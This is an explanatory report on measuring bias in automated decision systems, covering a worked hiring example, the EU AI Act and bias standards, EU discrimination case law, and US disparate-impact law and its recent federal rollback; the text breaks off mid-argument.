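# Bias detection in automated decision systems: what the law requires and what fairness standards could be measured

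## What is bias in an automated decision system, and why would a regulator measure it?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or produces scores, ranks or recommendations that influence those decisions. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to approve or refuse mortgages, landlords to screen tenants, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Bias detection means checking whether a system disadvantages some groups of people, usually by comparing its results across groups. Discrimination law in the European Union and the United States applies to these systems, and a growing number of rules require organisations to look for bias in them. Most of these rules do not specify how to measure bias or how much is unacceptable.

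The definition of an automated decision system covers much more than AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments, includes anything from fixed rules to a neural network if it replaces or assists human judgment. That includes a résumé screener that passes the top candidates on to an interview and a summary that an officer reads before ruling on someone's eligibility. It excludes a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, where a regulation sets that age. California's 2025 employment rules, quoted in the National Law Review, likewise cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", so a system can fall under either definition even when a person makes the final decision.

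A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages the group without sufficient justification. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms, which include examples of both. In one, the federal employment commission alleged that recruiting software at a company called iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60, which would be disparate treatment. In another, rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening program had a disparate impact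 on low-income Black and Hispanic applicants. Both cases ended in settlements.

The nearest EU equivalents to the US concepts are direct and indirect discrimination. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination regulations* (Meding, 2025) illustrates both with a lender. An algorithm that refuses loans to everyone over 50 discriminates directly by age, while one that refuses people with a lot of grey hair discriminates indirectly, because grey hair is correlated with age. The match with US law is imperfect because direct discrimination in the EU requires no intent.

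### A worked example

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,200 applicants from two groups and either advances each one to an interview or rejects them. Suppose we also know which applicants could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 160 |
| Applicants whom the tool advances | 240 | 90 |
| Qualified and advanced (true positives) | 200 | 75 |
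| Unqualified but advanced (false positives) | 40 | 15 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 200 | 85 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 360 | 225 |

A true positive is a qualified applicant whom the tool advances, and a false positive is an unqualified applicant whom it advances. "Positive" refers only to the tool's answer, here "advance", so a positive can be bad for the person, as when a system flags someone for suspected fraud.

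The table counts qualified applicants, but real employers seldom learn whether a person they turned away would have done the job well. For most hiring tools, the figures in the lower half of the table are therefore partly guesses.

### Three things that people call bias

"Bias" is an awkward word to build a rule on. It can mean statistical error, unequal results between groups, or unlawful discrimination.

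In statistics, bias means systematic error, unlike random error, which balances out. In its 2022 publication on managing bias in AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quotes a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased in this sense, though it treats nobody unequally. But ISO's report on bias in AI, quoted in Mittelstadt's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2024), defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". That is much closer to what this field calls a disparity, which is a difference in results between groups. Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion that a court reaches after looking at the reasons for the decision as well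 as the numbers.

A disparity can occur even when a system makes no errors. If the hiring tool advanced every qualified applicant and nobody else, it would advance 400 of the 800 people in group A (50%) and 160 of the 400 in group B (40%).

A tool can also make errors without producing a disparity. The tool in the table turns away 285 qualified people and advances only 55 unqualified ones. If it had advanced another 30 people from group B, it would have advanced 30% of each group, but it would still have turned away at least 255 qualified people.

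Inferring unlawful discrimination from a disparity is just as unsafe. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that statistical parity "neither establishes nor excludes discrimination". A gap may be legally justified, though in EU law it can also be enough to shift the burden of proof onto the organisation. Equal results across groups can also conceal a violation. NIST gives the example of an applicant who fails an assessment because of a disability and loses the job as a result, which US lawyers call "screen out". This can happen even where disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else. Similarly, a system can show parity between men and women, and between Black and white applicants, and still disadvantage Black women. According to Meding, it is an open question whether the EU's Court of Justice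 would recognise disadvantage based on combined characteristics as a form of discrimination in its own right.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that the law often treats a decision as discriminatory even when the prediction behind it is correct, because disparate impact doctrine can require the decision-maker to adjust or offer an alternative. Conversely, a credit model that overstates everyone's risk of default by the same amount is a bad model, but that error alone does not make it discriminatory.

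### How bias gets in without intent

People can build a biased system without intending to. Most of these systems learn from records of earlier cases, which are labeled with outcomes such as whether a person got the job or defaulted. Where the labels record unfair decisions, the system reproduces them. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that rejects women because it mimics a company's male-dominated workforce.

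Unrepresentative data cause a different problem. A pattern that holds for the majority may not hold within a minority, so the minority can receive wrong decisions more often, a point that *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) takes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Mittelstadt mentions systems that classify skin cancer less well on darker skin, perhaps because the training images contain too little of it. Better sampling may help here, but it doesn't correct unfair labels, because even a representative sample would include them.

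A proxy is a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic. Mittelstadt imagines a CV screener that links career breaks to poor job performance. It disadvantages people who took parental leave even if the data doesn't record who is a parent, because career breaks carry much of that information. Deleting the column for sex or race is therefore of limited use, because the other columns often encode the same information.

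The choice of what to predict is perhaps the easiest source of bias to overlook, because developers make it before they train anything. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The explanation, given in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, is unequal access to care. White patients are more likely to seek treatment, so their bills are higher than those of equally sick minority patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

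*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs, which was its stated job, equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who tested it only against costs would therefore have found nothing wrong, but it was badly biased when measured against illness. Statistical bias is always relative to a target that somebody has to choose. Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of costs and health. The new version reduced the bias by 86% by one measure.

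The same problem is harder to fix in criminal justice. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess defendants, is meant to estimate the risk of reoffending, but the available outcome is rearrest. Police do not arrest all groups at the same rate for the same conduct, so rearrest does not accurately measure reoffending. The size of the error is hard to establish because undetected crimes leave no record. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also found that a model can show a larger disparity than its data. They trained a regression model on COMPAS records and compared Black defendants with others by a ratio on which 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.48 in the data and 0.38 in the model's predictions, about a fifth further from parity.

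### From a table of counts to a standard

Because bias can enter a system in these ways, a regulator may find no memo that reveals a motive and no written rule that mentions sex or race. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US employment commission, warns that screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The system's results are often the best evidence available. Measurement also lets a regulator act early. Grazioso and colleagues observe that EU law defines indirect discrimination by the disadvantage that a practice *would* produce, so an auditor can test for it before the system has harmed anyone.

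It does not follow that there is an agreed way to measure. NIST found no uniform approach among US regulators and courts. Chien and colleagues found that academic fairness research, for all its rigour, often fails to meet the needs of investigators, who must quantify disparate impact, frequently without knowing which group each person belongs to. Anyone who wants to turn the hiring table into an enforceable standard has five decisions to make:

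1. Whom to compare. Group A against group B is the easy case. Once race, sex and age combine, the groups multiply and many become tiny. The standard must also fix the pool, which might be all 1,200 applicants or only the 560 qualified ones. Comparing like with like sounds fair, but if the "qualification" is itself a proxy, the comparison hides the disparity. Pooling can mislead as well: Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

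2. What to measure. The standard could look at the share of each group that the tool advances, or at the mistakes it makes. Grazioso and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable value judgment that depends on the setting. A clinic has no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women if the disease is commoner in one sex.

3. How to allow for chance. If group B had 40 members and the tool advanced nine of them, three more would bring it level with group A. US courts have relied on tests of statistical significance to rule out luck. As of 2022, according to NIST, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a gap must also be large enough to matter in practice.

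4. What gap to tolerate. The tolerance is the largest disparity that a standard allows before something must follow. An American rule of thumb draws the line at four-fifths of the best-placed group's rate.

5. What follows when the gap exceeds the tolerance. It might be an inquiry, a demand for justification, a duty to correct the system or an order to stop using it. The size of the tolerance depends on this answer. A threshold that only prompts a question can afford to be strict, whereas one that takes a product off the market will do a lot of damage if it is wrong.

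A standard can leave most of these decisions to the organisation. A process standard prescribes steps, such as examining the training data, testing the results by group, keeping records and dealing with any problems found. An outcome standard prescribes a result, such as a minimum ratio between the two groups' rates. The employer in the example could conscientiously meet many process standards and still advance 240 people from group A and 90 from group B.

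On this point, the EU's AI Act mainly regulates process. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures, but, as Grazioso and colleagues note, it does not specify how to measure bias. European technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Mittelstadt expected them to offer methods of measurement but not to say which disparities are unlawful. Industry has considerable influence in the bodies that write the standards, and those bodies have long faced doubts about their democratic legitimacy and are reluctant to decide what equality requires. Their reluctance gives the companies under scrutiny a large say in what counts as a problem. The stated purpose of the planned European standard on managing bias, for example, includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". Companies may also get to choose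 how fairness is measured, and Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever metric makes the system look fair.

An outcome standard leaves much less of that room, because an outsider can check a number. But a regulator then has to defend the number in every setting where it applies, and equal rates do not guarantee that anyone is better off. The employer could equalise the two groups' rates by advancing 180 people from group A instead of 240. Both groups would then advance at 22.5%, but the number of people from group B who get an interview would not increase.

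## What does European Union law require about bias?

Two bodies of EU law apply to a biased decision system. The AI Act of 2024 treats systems much like products, and public authorities enforce the duties it imposes. Non-discrimination law is older and covers both human and automated decisions, but its enforcement depends mostly on individuals going to court. Neither sets a numerical limit on disparity.

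The AI Act's duties on bias apply mainly to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and parts of policing, or if it belongs to a regulated product such as a medical device. The provider, the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market, has most of the duties, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, has fewer. Software that only executes rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so the Act may not cover a points calculator for housing benefit, but the calculator could still breach discrimination law.

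None of the high-risk duties applies yet. For listed uses, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for regulated products it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law that moved these dates, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives the delay in technical standards as one reason. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original start dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text.

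### What the provider must do

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a continuous process in which the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and takes measures against them. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so the company that sells the hiring tool from the earlier example would have to consider whether the tool disadvantages group B. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who makes this judgment, but before the system reaches the market, usually only the provider is in a position to do so.

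Article 9 also comes close to requiring a fairness threshold. Providers must test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, but they choose the metrics and thresholds themselves. The hiring tool advances 30% of group A and 22.5% of group B, which gives an impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) of 0.75. The tool would pass if the provider had set a threshold of 0.70 but fail at 0.80. An authority could object that 0.70 does not suit a hiring tool, but the Act gives no figure to support the objection.

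Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Paragraph 2(g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases found. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. If this duty had applied to the developers of the American hospital algorithm, they would have had to write down that they were using patients' costs to measure their need for care, and someone might have questioned it.

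The data must be "sufficiently representative", again without specifying how much is sufficient. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, Article 10's duties cover only the data used to test it. The 2026 amendments moved the permission to use sensitive data for bias detection into a new Article 4a and widened it, but did not change the two core duties.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the provider must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Accuracy is a poor guide to disparity. The hiring tool is more accurate for group B, where it decides correctly on 300 of the 400 applicants (75%), than for group A, where it decides correctly on 560 of 800 (70%), but group B's applicants are less likely to get an interview.

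The same article covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from next. If the hiring tool retrained on the careers of people it had advanced, it would learn nothing about the 85 qualified people in group B whom it had rejected, and it might keep making the same mistake. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible". The Act does not specify how much bias may remain.

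Perhaps the most useful provision for an auditor is an annex requirement that the technical documentation for a high-risk system include the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". An authority can therefore ask for numbers and see which metrics the provider chose. But for most listed uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body checks the documentation before the system goes on sale.

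### What the deployer must do

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how they will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect, the "specific risks of harm" to those people, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

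The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so the employer in the hiring example could buy and use the tool without making this assessment, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

Article 27 does not require deployers to calculate disparities. A bank could satisfy the wording by naming women and ethnic minorities as affected groups and describing the risk of unfair refusal, without comparing refusal rates. The 2026 amendments move further towards form-filling by instructing the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, to develop a template questionnaire with an automated tool, and by letting deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. In December 2025, the Danish Institute for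 Human Rights and a civil society group published a more demanding guide, which deployers do not have to follow. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes it as calling for structured deliberation on how severe and likely the harms are, possibly involving the people affected.

### How far standards fill the gap

The EU has used the same division of labour for product safety since 1985. Legislation sets "essential requirements", and European standards organisations work out the technical detail. A standard becomes a harmonised standard with legal force once the European Commission accepts it and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. According to the Commission's 2025 standardisation request, systems that follow such a standard are presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that it covers. Providers can choose another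 route, but they must then show compliance themselves.

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. The committee could start from ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report also known as TR 24027, which describes ways to measure bias at every stage from data collection to use. Smith's *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023) counts 23 types of bias in the report. A companion document covers how to treat bias, and its European edition is CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). *Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal Internet Policy Review, stresses that the European edition is a technical specification, not a standard. A provider that follows it may well do better work, but gains no presumption of compliance.

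The draft prEN 18283 is meant to supply that presumption. According to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices in the algorithm. It includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system".

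That phrase could let a company excuse a bias by writing it into the system's specification. Suppose the specification for the hiring tool called for applicants without career breaks. The tool would then disadvantage parents as specified, and the provider might say that the bias was not unwanted. The scope weakens this reading in two ways. It says that the draft *includes* unwanted bias, which leaves room for other kinds, and it places the work "in the context of the AI Act". Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and a provider cannot make prohibited discrimination lawful by writing it into a specification. A well-drafted standard would make this explicit.

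Neither DIN's description nor ETUC's summary of the draft mentions a preferred metric or a numerical limit. The full text, which DIN sells rather than publishing freely, could still contain either. The committee's related draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management*, the Greek standards body's page on that draft. Since the committee set no level for risks in general, it seems unlikely to have set one for disparities between groups.

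*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed draft standards, with the aim of having standards available by the end of 2026. The two organisations also allowed drafts to be published without the usual second vote if they pass the public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment and national bodies vote. The law firm CMS notes that the fast-tracked drafts include the work on bias, and that critics think the shorter process weakens consensus.

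In February 2026 the committee was aiming to send prEN 18283, the draft standard on bias, to the Commission by 15 June, before the enquiry. DIN now lists a draft edition dated November 2026 but gives no enquiry dates. The risk management draft has an edition dated October, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives its German enquiry period as 11 September to 11 November. If the bias draft follows a similar schedule, comments on it would stay open into December.

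Only one AI standard has completed the process, and it offers a rough guide to the bias standard's timing. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures. ETUC reported that the draft failed its enquiry vote in January after drawing 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. That was about eight and a half months after the enquiry closed. If the bias standard takes as long, it will arrive in the autumn of 2027, a few weeks or months before providers of hiring and credit systems need it.

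### What counts as discrimination

Article 10 refers to discrimination prohibited under EU law, so a provider has to know what that law prohibits, which depends on the characteristic and the setting. EU directives prohibit race discrimination in employment, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. Sex discrimination law covers employment and most goods and services. The EU's general employment directive covers age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, but only at work, though national laws often go further.

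The directives define indirect discrimination in almost identical words. It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put members of a protected group at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others, unless the organisation can justify it objectively. To do so, the organisation must show that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary.

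Statistics are one way to show a disadvantage, and the leading case on their use is *Seymour-Smith*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1999. Two British women had lost their jobs, and UK law barred them from claiming unfair dismissal because they had worked for less than two years. They argued that the two-year rule discriminated against women. In 1985, when the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it.

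The Court held that a national judge should ask whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could satisfy the rule. A smaller gap might also be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. The Commission had proposed a test of statistical significance, but the Court did not make it the required test. Judges had to decide whether the figures covered enough people, whether they reflected chance or short-term effects, and whether they appeared significant in general. The Court thought the 1985 gap was not considerable on its face.

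The case returned to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The five judges had the same figures and the same guidance from Luxembourg, but split three to two on whether the disparity counted. The majority found that the gap, about ten men qualifying for every nine women, had lasted long enough to show a disparate effect. The court nevertheless upheld the rule as justified.

The Court did not say how to express the size of a gap, which is part of the difficulty. The table compares the British figures with those of the hiring tool.

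| | Better-placed group | Other group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year rule, 1985 | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 |
| Hiring tool | 30% | 22.5% | 7.5 | 0.75 |

The hiring tool has the smaller disparity if we subtract the rates, but a much larger one if we divide them. The British figures also look different if we count the people who failed the test. 31.1% of women failed it, compared with 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to lose protection. *Seymour-Smith* does not specify which of these comparisons a provider should use.

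### Why the Court has fixed no percentage

The Court has not set a numerical threshold, despite many chances to do so. In *Nolte* (1995), its Advocate General (a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges rule) noted that the Court had inferred discrimination where women were 89% of those affected, and thought 60% would probably be quite insufficient. The judges did not turn these figures into a rule.

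This reluctance stems partly from the division of work between the courts. When a national court refers a case, the Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the facts to the national judge, and how much weight to give statistics is largely a question of fact. The legislation has also moved away from statistical comparison. A 1997 directive defined indirect sex discrimination by its effect on a "substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The directives of 2000 replaced this with "particular disadvantage", a test modelled on the Court's free-movement cases. One of those cases, *O'Flynn* (1996), concerned a UK rule that allowed payments towards a funeral only if the burial took place in the UK. The Court did not require figures on how many migrant workers lost out, because the rule was by its nature liable to affect them more.

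In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at under two metres elsewhere. The Court held that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious, obvious or especially significant. It is enough that the burden falls particularly on people of one ethnic origin. A fixed tolerance for disparities fits poorly with this ruling, because a disparity below the threshold could still be unlawful. But where claimants rely on statistics, the Court has continued to look for a marked difference between the groups. In *Villar Láiz* (2019), on Spanish pensions for part-time workers, it gave the example of a rule that harms a significantly greater proportion of one sex.

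The case law therefore sets no figure that a provider can treat as safe. On evidence, the Court has been fairly generous to claimants who face an opaque system. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements that staff could not understand, and men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that where a pay system totally lacks transparency, a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees obliges the employer to prove that its practice is not discriminatory. In *Schuch-Ghannadi* (2019), it allowed a claimant to use general labour-market statistics where she could not reasonably obtain better ones.

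Both rulings could help an applicant rejected by a hiring tool, although the Court has not yet applied either ruling to such a tool. *Meister* (2012) is less helpful. A software developer who had twice applied for a job without getting an interview wanted to know whether the company had hired someone else. The Court found that she had no right to the information, but that a judge could count the company's refusal against it.

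### Who should decide?

Neither the Act nor the case law sets a figure, so the people who write prEN 18283 will influence which disparities providers notice or ignore. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, argues that JTC 21 is the wrong body to make these choices. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work and that outsiders cannot see whom the experts represent.

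This complaint is serious largely because the standards have legal weight, unlike an ordinary industry code. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed rock, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cites a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The survey is weak evidence. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered and that the sample may not be representative. The Commission also acknowledges that the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so the Commission cannot check the answers against a list of employers.

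The Commission's better argument is that it can reject a standard. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings without a vote, and in February 2025 they reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission also ruled that an existing international standard on AI management did not fit the Act, partly because the two are based on different ideas of risk.

When applied to bias, though, the review criteria conflict. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. Setting a fixed tolerance for discrimination would meet the first demand but probably involve interpreting the law, while letting each provider choose its own tolerance would avoid this but leave room for arbitrary choices. The drafters could instead specify how to calculate and report a disparity without saying whether it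 is legal, which would at least make different providers' results comparable.

The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, treats the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership lists as a significant issue because the standards may affect fundamental rights. The inquiry ended on 25 November. The decision, summarised in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finds no maladministration and makes suggestions for more transparency. This finding covers only the Commission's supervision of the process, not the broader question of whether a private committee should make these choices.

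As a matter of law, the committee does not settle anyone's rights, because the Act leaves that to the courts. The presumption of compliance covers Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and does not extend to the non-discrimination directives. A rejected applicant from group B could still sue the employer, and the provider's compliance with the standard would be no defence. Article 82 also lets authorities intervene against a system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers fundamental rights.

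But a court can only rule on the cases that reach it, and an applicant rejected by software may never suspect discrimination. The standard will shape every system whose provider follows it, starting before the first sale. Better access to evidence would narrow this difference in reach. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that enforce equality law, request the documentation providers must keep, so the metrics a provider chose to record could eventually support a discrimination claim.

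If the private committee's standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of compliance. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

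## What does United States law require about bias?

The United States has no general federal law on AI bias comparable to the EU's AI Act. Discrimination law applies to decisions by software as it does to decisions by managers. In employment, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Federal agencies have stopped enforcing much of the law on disparate impact since April 2025, but Congress has not repealed it, and private claimants can still sue. State laws differ widely, and the main ones on AI and hiring rarely require testing whether results differ by group.

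### Title VII's three steps

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991.

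A disparate-impact claim now has three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets them out, then criticizes how the government has applied them. The Office is the part of the Justice Department that advises the rest of the executive branch on the law.

1. A disparity. The claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
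2. A business justification. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. An alternative. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

The hiring tool from the earlier example advances 30% of group A and 22.5% of group B. With 1,200 applicants, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The claimant also has to show that the tool caused the gap. In *Wards Cove* (1989), most of an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were nonwhite, while most of its other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that this imbalance was not enough, because the workers had to identify the hiring practice that caused it.

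Software makes this step easier in one respect, since a screening tool is a single practice that usually leaves records, but those records are hard to get. Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This could help where nobody can say which of a model's inputs produced the gap.

At the second step, the employer could show that 275 of the 330 people the tool advances are qualified (83%), compared with 47% of all applicants. This would be good evidence that the tool measures something the job requires, although a real employer would seldom know how many of the rejected applicants were qualified. At the third step, the claimant might produce another tool that advances 30% of each group and identifies qualified people just as reliably.

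Title VII does not specify a metric or a tolerance. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. The Guidelines also treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with a study showing that it predicts performance, samples the actual work or measures a trait the job needs. They do not require a validity study if the procedure has no adverse impact. The Guidelines therefore gave employers a reason to calculate selection rates by group and a recognised way to defend any gap they found.

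### The federal withdrawal

In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump objected that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. According to the law firm Ogletree, the order directed agencies to "deprioritize" such claims, and the EEOC has since ordered the dismissal of pending complaints. An executive order cannot amend a statute, but agencies can choose which cases to bring and can rewrite their own regulations, and several have done both.

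In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Many police departments and courts receive grants from the Department, and some use tools that estimate the risk of reoffending. The Department reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and that Congress had never added disparate impact to it, as it had to Title VII. The Supreme Court had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI. Enforcement therefore depended on the agencies, and the Department's change leaves little scope to challenge the disparate impact of these tools under Title VI.

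The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a similar change for lending. Its amended Regulation B, in force since July 2026, no longer recognises disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Bureau is now unlikely to act against a lender whose credit model refuses one group more often unless there is evidence that the lender intended to discriminate.

Other agencies followed in the summer of 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the department will treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the school intended to discriminate. The Federal Trade Commission, which could have acted against companies selling biased software, gave up disparate-impact cases in August. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race, according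 to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC has also voted to withdraw its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records.

The EEOC and the Justice Department are close to rescinding the Uniform Guidelines but apparently have not finished. The EEOC planned to publish a final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's rescission had gone to the White House for review, and the Justice Department's own version was under review by mid-October. No final rule from either agency had been reported by early December.

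The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for hiring federal civil servants, issued an interim rule in July 2026 that removed the Guidelines from its regulations. OPM still requires federal hiring tests to be job-related, professionally developed and based on "sound job analysis". Agencies must therefore still show that a hiring test suits the job, but OPM's rules no longer refer them to the Guidelines' test for disparity.

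Two further proposals would reduce the data available for measuring bias. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports that employers and other organisations file on the make-up of their workforce. Private employers with at least 100 employees currently file a yearly breakdown of their staff by job category, sex, race and national origin, at an estimated total cost of $273 million. The other proposal would end the duty under the Guidelines to keep records that permit analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

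For hiring tools, losing the selection records would matter more than losing the workforce reports. A workforce report shows who works for a company but not who applied, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. Employers still had a duty to keep selection records as of the summer. In June the White House office that reviews regulations extended its approval for collecting this information. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, stresses that Title VII supports the duty independently of the order on federal contractors that President Trump revoked in 2025.

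### Does liability for disparities make employers discriminate?

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which EEOC chair Andrea Lucas requested in February, contains the fullest legal case for the withdrawal. The Office concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional, but not that the statute itself is void.

The Office of Legal Counsel starts its argument from the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group, so an employer that is liable for disparities almost always faces legal risk. Defending each requirement is slow and expensive. It can be cheaper to adjust the results until they are equal across groups, which means making decisions by race. The office argues that because the government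 may not order employers to do that, it may not pressure them into doing it either.

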